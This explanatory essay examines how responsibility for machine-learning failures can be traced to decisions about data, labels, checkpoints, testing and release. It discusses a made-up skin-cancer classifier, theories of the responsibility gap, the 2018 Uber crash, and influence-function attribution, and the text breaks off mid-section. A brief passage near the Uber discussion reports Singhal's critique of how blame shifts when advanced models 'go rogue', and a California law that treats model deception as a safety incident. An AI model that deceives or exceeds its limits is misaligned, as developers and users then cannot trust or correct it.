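# Tracing Accountability for Machine-Learning Failures to Data, Training and Stopping Decisions

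## Which decisions make a learned system behave as it does?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To make software that recognises skin cancer, for instance, a programmer collects photographs that doctors have marked as cancer or harmless, then runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its answers mostly agree with the doctors'. The programmer does not have to write rules about the colour, border and size of a mole. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from this kind of training. Face recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way.

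A learned system can hurt people even when all its code works as the programmer intended. People also shape the system through development decisions, such as which examples to use, how long to train and what to test before release. Holding a person or a company responsible for a failure requires finding out which of these decisions mattered, and that is harder than finding a mistake in a program.

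### Faults in code and faults in weights

In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in the software its devices use to check that a "secure" website is genuine. An instruction to jump to the end of the procedure appeared twice in a row, and the second copy made the program skip its final check and report success. *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple* (Bland, 2014) recounts that this left hundreds of millions of devices open to eavesdropping over 17 months. A reader who knows the programming language can see the mistake, and deleting one line corrects it. Bland, a former Google programmer, also pointed out that the file contained six near-identical copies of the routine and that no small automated test covered it. He held Apple's testing culture responsible rather than any individual. Human choices therefore lie behind a coding bug too, but the investigation can start from an identifiable error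 in the code.

Learned systems today are usually neural networks, in which layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when a model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A large network has billions of weights, none of them written by hand. A wrong answer depends on very many weights at once, most of which also help to produce right answers, so an engineer cannot correct mistakes about melanomas on dark skin, for example, by changing one weight. Engineers normally change the data or the settings and train the model again.

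In *AI Malpractice*, the legal scholar Choi (2024) describes conventional software as top-down, because programmers write every line for a purpose, and learned models as bottom-up, because patterns in the data govern their structure. Choi argues that modellers exercise most of their discretion while preparing for training, since they no longer intervene once it begins. That seems right about training itself, but people also choose among the finished models, test them and release them, and those choices can do as much damage.

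### The steps of development

Development starts when someone decides what the system should predict. *Appendix A* of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST issued in 2023, assigns such design work to data scientists, product managers, subject experts and funders, among others. They often cannot record the outcome they care about, so they use a substitute. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of developers who want to predict crime and use arrests to measure it. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Even a model that predicted arrests perfectly would exaggerate the danger those residents pose.

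Data engineers and outside suppliers then gather the data. Much of the labelling is tedious, and Choi notes that modellers delegate it to low-skilled workers or avoid it by reusing someone else's dataset. Dataset composition means what a training set contains and lacks, and how people have labelled it. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms, for instance, in pictures from Pakistan or India. Labels can also mislead. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, the label "diagnosed" understates how many women have it.

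Machine-learning engineers then pick the type of model and its settings, such as the number of layers and how far each mistake shifts the weights. They do this largely by trial and error, within ranges that have worked before. Often they start from a model that another company has trained, and so inherit choices they never saw. They can go wrong by fitting a single model to groups that differ. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. Suresh and Guttag point out that a single model may therefore not be the best one for any group, even if every group is equally common in the data.

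The training algorithm goes through the examples repeatedly, and if it continues long enough, the model can start to fit accidents of those examples, such as a stray hair in one photograph. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model score very well on the data it has seen and poorly on new cases. To detect it, developers divide their data before training. They use the training set, commonly half to four-fifths of the whole, to adjust the model's weights, and keep the test set out of training so that it can stand in for future cases. Many developers also set aside a validation set to compare versions of the model during development. In early stopping, they end training before the model fits its training examples perfectly, typically when results on the validation set stop improving.

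Choosing when to end training is one kind of stopping decision, a term that also covers the choice to end data collection, testing or the search for a better model. The engineers who run the training usually decide when to end it, within a budget that managers set. If they stop too late, the model overfits, and if they stop too early, it has not yet learned the task. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, go through a long first stage of training on broad data and then a second stage of refinement, which a different company sometimes carries out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specifications. People decide what those specifications are and whether the model has met them.

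Strictly, the training cutoff is the date after which no new data enters the model, but people also use the phrase for the end of training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, a specification sheet for one of its language models, gives a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026; a reader cannot tell from either date when training ended. Some developers state no cutoff. DeepSeek gave none for a model it released in August 2025, and *LLMLagBench* (2025), a method for detecting where a model's knowledge stops, put it at July 2024. Even when developers report a cutoff, *Dated Data* (2024) found that models' knowledge of a given source often stopped at a very different date, partly because the contents of large web-page collections do not match the dates on those collections. A doctor who asks such a model about a recently withdrawn drug may get an answer from before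 the withdrawal, even if training finished recently.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and at the end they choose one, usually from several training runs. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the team keeping the "best" model by whatever measure it has adopted, such as average accuracy on the test set. An average can hide a small group for whom the model works badly. Choosing a model by its test score also means that the score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance on new data. Suresh and Guttag therefore want developers to compare models on validation data and leave the test set untouched until the end.

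Testing often falls to the same engineers, although NIST would ideally separate the people who verify and validate a system from those who test and evaluate it. The typical failure is an evaluation gap, a difference between the cases the developers tested and the cases that arise in use. For example, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common benchmarks for face analysis. Commercial systems performed much worse on those faces, but the benchmarks contained so few of them that the errors barely lowered the systems' scores.

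Release involves at least a developer, who builds the model, and a deployer, who puts it to use, though these may be the same organisation. Executives at the developer approve the product, and a hospital, court or bank decides to buy it and tells its staff what to do with the output. Either the developer or the deployer sets the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A system can do harm merely because people use it for a task it was not built for. For example, some courts have used tools built to predict reoffending, not to guide sentencing, to help determine the length of a sentence.

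After release, operators and auditors are supposed to watch the results, sometimes with help from the original designers. Populations change, and data that described Boston's residents thirty years ago does not describe them now. If nobody compares the system's answers with what later happened to the people concerned, a fault that appears after release can continue for years.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

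Identifying the decision behind a failure does not fully settle who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal contribution is the widest. On their test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the harm. It need not be the only cause or the main one. A worker who labelled photographs exactly as instructed may be a cause of a misdiagnosis, and so may the manager who wrote the instructions.

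Moral blame also requires that the person could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. The manager may meet these conditions, but the labeller probably meets none of them.

Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Cooper and colleagues take this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls the judging party a "forum". The forum might be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. A chief executive can owe such an explanation without having done anything blameworthy.

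Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear another legal consequence. Here it arises most often through negligence, the law of careless harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is slightly too strong as a general rule. Ryan and colleagues (2024) observe in *What's my role?* that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The standard case is an employer who must pay for an employee's mistake, though the employee still caused the harm.

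NHS England, which runs England's health service, has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. But if causing a harm is only one of several conditions for blame, an investigator can say what caused a misdiagnosis without accusing anybody. Separating causation from blame does not shift responsibility to the software. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems can cause harm but cannot be blameworthy or liable.

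### An invented skin-cancer classifier

This question can be hard to answer even when the facts are clear. In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to spot skin cancer on 10,000 images, of which 300 show dark-skinned patients. The test set includes 1,000 melanomas, the most dangerous common form of skin cancer, and 30 of these come from dark-skinned patients. The classifier catches 940 of the 1,000, or 94%. Although the code has no errors, the classifier catches only 21 of the 30 melanomas from dark-skinned patients (70%), compared with 919 of the other 970 (just under 95%).

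Cooper and colleagues imagined a similar detector with 94% accuracy and noted that, as long as it performs as promised, its developers can conveniently say they expected every mistake. The lopsided data in the invented case is plausible, since fair skin often makes up more than 70% of the images in real collections, according to *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026). The size of real performance gaps is less certain. When *Predictive Representativity* (2025) tested classifiers on 165 images from Bogotá, one model caught 78.9% of malignant lesions on darker skin and 88.6% on lighter skin, a difference that could be due to chance.

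So which decision was at fault? There are several candidates.

- The 300 images. The company could reply that it sampled fairly. Lifetime melanoma risk in the United States is about 0.1% for Black people and 3% for White people, by the figures in *MST-AI* (2025). But the same source reports that the cancer had already spread at diagnosis in 34.1% of Black patients, against 12.6% of White patients, so these are people for whom a missed melanoma is an especially serious matter. And a sample that mirrors the population can still hold too few examples of a small group for the model to work well on it.
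- The labels. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) warns that cancers on darker skin may sit in a dataset under the label "non-cancerous". In that case more images of the same kind would make the classifier worse.
- The choice of checkpoint. Suppose another saved version caught 28 of the 30 but eight fewer of the rest. Its total would be 939, and a team that went by the total would have thrown it away.
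- The testing. Perhaps nobody worked out the figure of 21 before release. Large skin-image datasets often lack skin-tone labels, as *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) points out, and a team without them cannot calculate it.
- The release. A hospital with many dark-skinned patients may have bought the classifier on the strength of the 94% and never asked for more.

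In a story told by Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague, whose hiring model marks women down, also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because his labels were human ratings of the candidates, and the new ratings were as prejudiced as the old ones. The two failures had looked alike from outside. Likewise, neither the company nor a patient's lawyer can tell from the test result alone whether nine of 30 melanomas were missed because of too few images, wrong labels or a badly chosen checkpoint.

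## Why is it hard to say who is to blame?

Suppose investigators found that the hypothetical classifier missed nine melanomas because its training set had too few images of dark skin. A product manager had set the image budget, a data engineer had chosen the clinics that supplied the images, and a colleague had approved the dataset without checking skin tone, which nobody had been assigned to do. All three contributed to a failure that none of them decided alone, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Some philosophers go further and argue that learned systems can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, however careful the investigation.

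### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that so many government officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official personally, by asking what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

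Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, later extended this to large organisations. He spends much of his argument rejecting excuses, such as the claim that a colleague would have done the same thing if the person had refused. That is often true in a company, because employees can replace one another. But if it excuses one employee, it excuses all the others, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other sufficient action been present.

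Executives often plead ignorance, but Thompson holds them responsible if they should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable, even if they did not foresee what a particular team would do. Managers who reward people for finishing quickly, for instance, should expect some staff to neglect safety. In the invented case, the product manager could have known that a classifier tends to learn badly from very few examples, even though she could not have known which patient's melanoma it would miss.

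Thompson admits that this has limits, because even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm may be much larger than anything those people did individually. He suggests giving named people the continuing job of finding and correcting faults in how the organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect it. They would have to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it. A company that trains medical classifiers could appoint someone to check every dataset and give that person the power to delay a release. This would make it easier to say who was at fault the next time a classifier fails, though it would not settle who was at fault for the nine missed melanomas.

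### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised this problem for computing in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited her argument for machine learning. Nissenbaum started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. She worried that computers would make both conditions harder to establish, so that fewer people would step forward to answer for harm. She described four barriers to accountability.

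Many hands obscure who caused the harm. Nissenbaum found the difficulty at four levels:

- Software comes from companies in which no single person makes all the decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of it, and they borrow other parts from outside.
- The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
- It runs on hardware, so a failure may lie in the code, in the machine or in the connection between them.

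Talk of "bugs" obscures fault because programmers describe errors as natural and inevitable, and people come to treat them like bad weather. People also blame the computer itself for an injury, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting, and once they have that explanation they tend to stop looking for a human one. Ownership without liability can be a problem even when everyone knows who was at fault, because software companies keep the rights to their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

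Machine learning makes several of these barriers higher. Training and testing take many rounds, and different people may work on each. A bias in the dataset can grow when the team later chooses among models. Cooper and colleagues point out that harm can even come from the choice of a random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

Developers also build on other companies' models and toolkits. For example, Google trained the language model BERT for general use, and smaller companies adapt it to their own tasks. If an adapted version treats some group unfairly, the smaller company may have used BERT for an unsuitable task, or Google may have said too little about which tasks it was suitable for. Each borrowed model is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

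Their point about statistical error is the most important for learned systems. In 1996 a company that called its mistake an unavoidable bug was often just making an excuse, but today the excuse is partly true. Any useful classifier makes some mistakes, and engineers distrust one that makes none because it has probably overfitted. The invented company can therefore reasonably say that it expected to miss about 6% of melanomas. But that doesn't explain why it missed 30% of those on dark skin, since nothing in statistics required the errors to fall mainly on those patients. Cooper and colleagues also note that a bug once considered inevitable can come to count as carelessness when a new tool makes such errors easier to find.

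The evidence is mixed on whether people blame the computer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments. In one, participants read short accounts based on publicised AI failures. When an account described a moral violation, they attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. People who work with AI see the limits of blaming it. "We cannot put an algorithm to jail," one told the interviewers for *No One to Blame* (2026). The same work reports that companies still use disclaimers and terms of service to shift accountability to others, including end users.

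### Who must answer to whom?

Blaming someone requires finding who was at fault, but an organisation can decide in advance who will have to explain any failure. Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability, quoted in *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), allows for this. Under it, an actor owes a forum an explanation, and the forum can ask questions. A company that publishes a report but never has to answer questions about it therefore does not meet the definition.

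To apply the definition, we must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The actor might be the chief executive of the company that made the hypothetical classifier, even if she never saw the dataset, because of her position or because she can get an explanation from her staff. It is less obvious to whom she is accountable. The classifier exposed every dark-skinned patient to a higher risk of a missed melanoma, but only some of them had one missed. Cooper and colleagues ask, in general terms, whether developers must answer to the whole group or only to those who were harmed. It would be odd to exclude the rest of the group, since they could still be harmed if nobody corrects the fault.

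An organisation can also be very accountable to one forum and hardly at all to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but much less so to the people its decisions affect. The classifier's maker might send detailed reports to the hospitals that buy it and nothing to patients. Lechterman thinks accountability gaps arise when the parties disagree about who must account to whom, or when those who must give an account cannot do so. A regulator can fix the first problem with a rule. The second is harder to fix, because an executive cannot explain a failure that her engineers do not understand.

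### Supply chains with nobody in overall control

Bovens's scheme also requires the forum to find the right actor, which can be difficult when several companies run parts of the system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that most earlier work was written with a single organisation in mind. Today a developer commonly rents a finished model from a large provider. The developer's application sends data over the internet to the provider, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The provider may in turn rent its computers from someone else and buy its labelled data from a third company.

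Suppose the maker of the invented classifier sold it in this form, and a clinic's app sent it photographs. The clinic controls who uses the app, the app's developer chooses which model to call, and the classifier's maker can change the model without touching the app. A cloud company controls the computers. If the classifier misses melanomas on dark skin, so does every app that relies on it. The app's developer may notice that something is wrong but be unable to tell where in the chain the fault arose.

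Cobbe and colleagues call the limit on what each company can see the "accountability horizon". A company may know little about others only one or two steps away. The chain can also change from one use to the next. For example, if a system detects a face in a video, it may send the image to a separate service that identifies the person. They conclude that typically no single actor is in overall control.

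Cobbe and colleagues stress, however, that power in these chains is very unequal. A large provider has many customers and hardly depends on any one of them, while each customer may be unable to operate without the provider and usually has to accept its standard contract. It would be reasonable to ask more of the provider, at least about faults in the model itself. European data protection law already allows several parties to share responsibility in this way. The EU's highest court has repeatedly held that more than one company can be a "controller" of the same chain of data processing.

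Even when only two parties are involved, they may disagree about which of them made the decision. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had systematically denied care that physicians had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) recounts that UnitedHealth denied wrongdoing and said the tool was only a clinical guide and had never made coverage decisions. If that is right, the people who made those decisions should be able to explain them, but if the families are right, those who chose to use the tool bear more responsibility.

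### The claim that nobody is to blame

In all these cases there is someone to blame, even if it is hard to find out who. The idea of a responsibility gap is that sometimes there is no such person. The classic argument dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
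2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which states what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the maker is.
3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it is in use, and nobody can read off what a neural network has learned. Neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
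4. So, for a growing class of machine actions, neither of them has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up machines that learn, so he concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this particular delay.

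The third step is weaker for many learned systems than for the lift. Matthias's strongest cases are machines that keep learning while in use, but a company can finish training a skin-cancer classifier, fix its weights and test it before anyone relies on it. The company still cannot predict each answer, but with suitable test data it can estimate how often the classifier will be wrong, and for which patients.

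This matters because responsibility does not normally require anyone to predict the particular harm. A brewer who sells contaminated beer does not know which customer will fall ill. Thompson's answer to the ignorant executive, that it is enough for harm of that kind to have been probable, also applies here. The fault may therefore lie in releasing a system whose behaviour one cannot predict. Matthias nearly conceded this in a footnote, where he allowed that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning about their dangers. He called that "a different point", but it seems to be the main one in deciding whether the maker is to blame.

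Matthias also discussed a system for diagnosing lung cancer. Its designers had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant it raised more false alarms, and he argued that the programmer had done the best he could. That may well be true, but the trade-off shows that the programmer knew about the errors and chose which kind to risk, so he can be asked to defend that choice. If his defence is good, nobody is to blame for the harm the false alarms cause, as also happens in ordinary medicine.

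Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody deserves blame for the harm, in which case nothing is missing, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also denies that technology creates a gap, arguing that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines.

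Peter Königs is more cautious, and in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* he asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that Königs cannot accept that gaps exist and remain unconcerned, because calling something a responsibility gap already means saying that something is wrong. This is partly a dispute about the word "gap". A family that loses someone to an error no one could reasonably have prevented may need money and an explanation, but it does not follow that they need someone to blame.

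A different approach is to look for the human intention behind the failure. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) asks whose intent, at which stage of development, did most to make a harmful output possible. This works well when, for example, a company deliberately trained a chatbot to keep users talking. It works less well for the invented classifier, where nobody intended to leave out dark-skinned patients. They were left out because nobody thought about them, as is often the case with negligence.

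### Can a company be responsible when its members are not?

Philosophers found possible gaps in responsibility in committees before they found them in machines. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release the hypothetical classifier. They vote separately on whether the data, the labels and the testing are good enough, and the company releases it if a majority approves each of the three. Each manager doubts only one of these, but opposes the release because of that doubt.

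| | Data good enough? | Labels good enough? | Testing good enough? | Favours release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Released under the rule |

All three oppose the release, but it goes ahead. The philosopher Philip Pettit used cases like this to argue that there may be no individual to hold responsible for what a group does. He and Christian List argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that the group itself can be responsible in such cases. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to weigh the relevant evidence, and control what it does. A company with a working procedure for approving products can plausibly meet all these conditions.

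Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, doubt that the managers escape responsibility. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if that person was capable of acting intentionally, contributed causally, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a contributor. They use essentially the same test for causation as Porter and colleagues, in which a cause is a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. Manager A could have voted against the labels as well as the data. With B's vote, that would have made a majority against the labels and stopped the release. A would have had to misreport their opinion of the labels, but Braham and van Hees consider this a reasonable option. In a real company, A could also have objected to the rule.

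They define a responsibility void as a situation in which people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. One arises when two friends forget to agree on where to meet and each goes to a different, equally likely place. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had a better option. Another arises when everyone involved has a justified but false belief. This is perhaps the closest the invented case could come to Matthias's gap. If the company and the doctors who supplied its labels all had good reason to trust the labels, the labels could be wrong without anyone having been careless.

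Braham and van Hees call a group's decision procedure complete if it can never produce a void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features. They then prove that every procedure that is both complete and uniform has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. A group without a dictator must therefore accept the possibility of voids, or of what Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

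They prefer fragmentation, which seems right for learned systems. A data engineer could be responsible for the shortage of images, for example, and a tester for the failure to notice its effects. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for the same things. But fragmentation makes it harder for an outsider to see who is responsible for what. The theorem shows that some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the people involved know the relevant facts and have reasonable alternatives, though employees at the bottom of a supply chain often have neither.

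A victim can be compensated before the question of blame is settled. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that deciding who is to blame and deciding who must compensate the victim require different information, and that answering one question does not settle the other. So a court could order the maker of the classifier to pay a patient even if nobody discovers which of its engineers was careless. The patient may still want to know, and so may the company if it wants to avoid another failure.

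### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not decide guilt, published its findings in late 2019.

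The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's system was driving.

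Only the changing labels seem to be a fault the system had learned, since self-driving cars normally recognise objects with trained models. The NTSB did not trace them to particular training data. People had programmed or decided the rest, including the one-second delay, the treatment of earlier positions and the disabling of Volvo's brakes. The changing labels were so dangerous largely because of what the engineers had programmed the system to do when a label changed. The engineers knew that labels could change, and they could have asked what would happen then without predicting that the system would misclassify a woman with a bicycle, so Matthias's argument does little to excuse them.

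The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings of its drivers, although it could have. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

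Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The criminal blame fell on the driver, Vasquez, who was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations like Vasquez's. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, as Singhal (2026) summarises her idea in *The Conscience Fallacy*, responsibility for a failure falls on a human operator who had limited control over an automated system, which protects the system's reputation. The term fits Vasquez only in part. She could have braked, and she was looking at her phone when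 her job was to watch the road, so she deserved some blame. But she hardly deserved all of the criminal blame, because Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge such cases this way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports that Awad and colleagues found people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea from operators to the hidden workers who correct AI systems' mistakes. When these workers report an error, the company may use the report as training data without treating it as a professional's warning, and the workers have no authority to fix the fault themselves.

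Singhal argues that the reverse now happens with the most advanced AI models. When people say that a model has "gone rogue", the model gets the blame, and attention moves away from the people who chose its data, ranked its answers and set the limits it crossed. He criticises a California law on these grounds, because it counts certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer as a critical safety incident without mentioning, in that definition, whoever prompted, configured or deployed the model. Singhal acknowledges that the law places duties on developers elsewhere, but an incident report that described only the model's behaviour would still leave out most of what an investigator needs to know.

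## Can a failure be traced to the data or to a stage of training?

To find out whether certain training data caused a failure, an investigator would ideally compare the model with one trained without that data. The second model usually doesn't exist, so the question is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened under different conditions. The company in the invented example might ask whether its classifier would still have missed nine of the 30 melanomas on dark skin if the company had left out images from a clinic whose labels it now distrusts. It could also ask whether the classifier would have done better without a particular stage of training, such as a final round of refinement.

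Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training data changed a model's behaviour, and stage attribution methods do the same for a stage of training. For small models, some of these estimates are now close to the true effect. But knowing what caused a failure does not establish who was at fault, and some of the decisions that matter most do not appear in the estimates.

### Retraining without the data

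The simplest method is to remove the suspect data, train again and compare the two models. Each test takes a full training run, which is practical for a small image classifier but usually not for a large language model.

Retraining a model once can give a misleading result, even if a company can afford to do it. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the classifier caught 21 of the 30 melanomas when trained with the clinic's images and 24 when trained without them, the company could not tell whether the images had done harm or the difference was due to chance. It would have to train several models each way and compare the averages.

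Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large the effect of chance can be. They trained a small image classifier 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs. For a typical test image, the variance from chance was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of half. Averaging several runs divides the chance variance by the number of runs, so it would take about 34 runs on each half to reduce it to a tenth of the variance from the data. In two language tasks the ratio was much lower, 0.19 and 0.39, probably in part because those runs started from models that had already had extensive training. A clinic that supplied 200 of 10,000 images would usually make less difference than half of the data, so chance could easily hide its effect.

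### Estimates that avoid retraining

In 2017 Koh and Liang showed, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, how to estimate the effect of a training example on a neural network without retraining it. They borrowed the idea from statistics. Imagine that each example has a dial, normally set to 1, and that turning the dial to 0 removes the example. The example's influence is the rate at which the model's output changes when someone turns the dial very slightly. The method assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to 0, and that the effects of several examples simply add up:

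change in output from removing a group ≈ −(sum of the influences of its members)

Suppose the output is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is about one patient's photograph. If the influences of the distrusted clinic's 200 images add up to 0.3, removing them should lower the loss by about 0.3.

For simple models such as linear regression, this works almost perfectly. In a large neural network the influences are hard to calculate, and for years researchers relied on approximations. To test a method, they remove many random sets of examples, retrain each time, and check how well the method predicted the order of the resulting losses. A score of 1 means a perfect order, and a score near 0 is no better than guessing. Vary and colleagues tested EK-FAC, a standard approximation, on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. It scored 0.46, even with its estimates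 averaged over ten models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) did much better by calculating the influences exactly, working backwards through every step of the training run. When a random 1% of the data was removed, it scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached 0.25. It scored 0.97 on the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where existing methods did no better than guessing. Examining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one chip for a small image classifier.

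Ilyas and Engstrom got these results by fixing all the random choices, so that the same data always produces the same model. This suits an investigation into why one particular model misread the patient's photograph. But it makes blame harder to judge. If the clinic's images led to the mistake only because the computer happened to shuffle them into an unfortunate order, whoever chose the clinic contributed to the mistake but was also unlucky. Averages over many training runs are better evidence of whether the choice was bad.

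The amount of computation also rises with the number of separate outputs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single calculation can cover any weighted combination of outputs. The company could therefore examine the average error on the nine missed melanomas with one calculation. It could also estimate the influences for every patient from a smaller number of combinations, but the results would be much less reliable than separate calculations for a few patients. When Chen, Golubovic and colleagues used 100 combinations to estimate the influences for 500 separate outputs, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.45 on images and from 0.995 to 0.55 on a small language model.

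Even exact influences become less accurate as more data is removed, because the straight-line assumption breaks down. In the same image experiments, the score for the full calculation dropped from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. All these tests removed examples at random. An investigator would more often remove a set of similar images, and the estimate might then be less accurate, since few similar images would remain to compensate for the loss.

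A more basic limit is that attribution can't measure the influence of images that were never collected. If the invented classifier fails because it had only 300 images of dark skin, those 300 may all have helped. Attribution would then correctly show that removing any of them makes the classifier worse, but it wouldn't find an image to blame for the failure. The company would have to collect more images and train again, as the engineer with the smile detector did.

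### Which documents taught the model a falsehood?

People often want to know which documents led a language model to make a particular statement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a model with four billion weights on made-up facts. The model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers knew exactly which documents were responsible.

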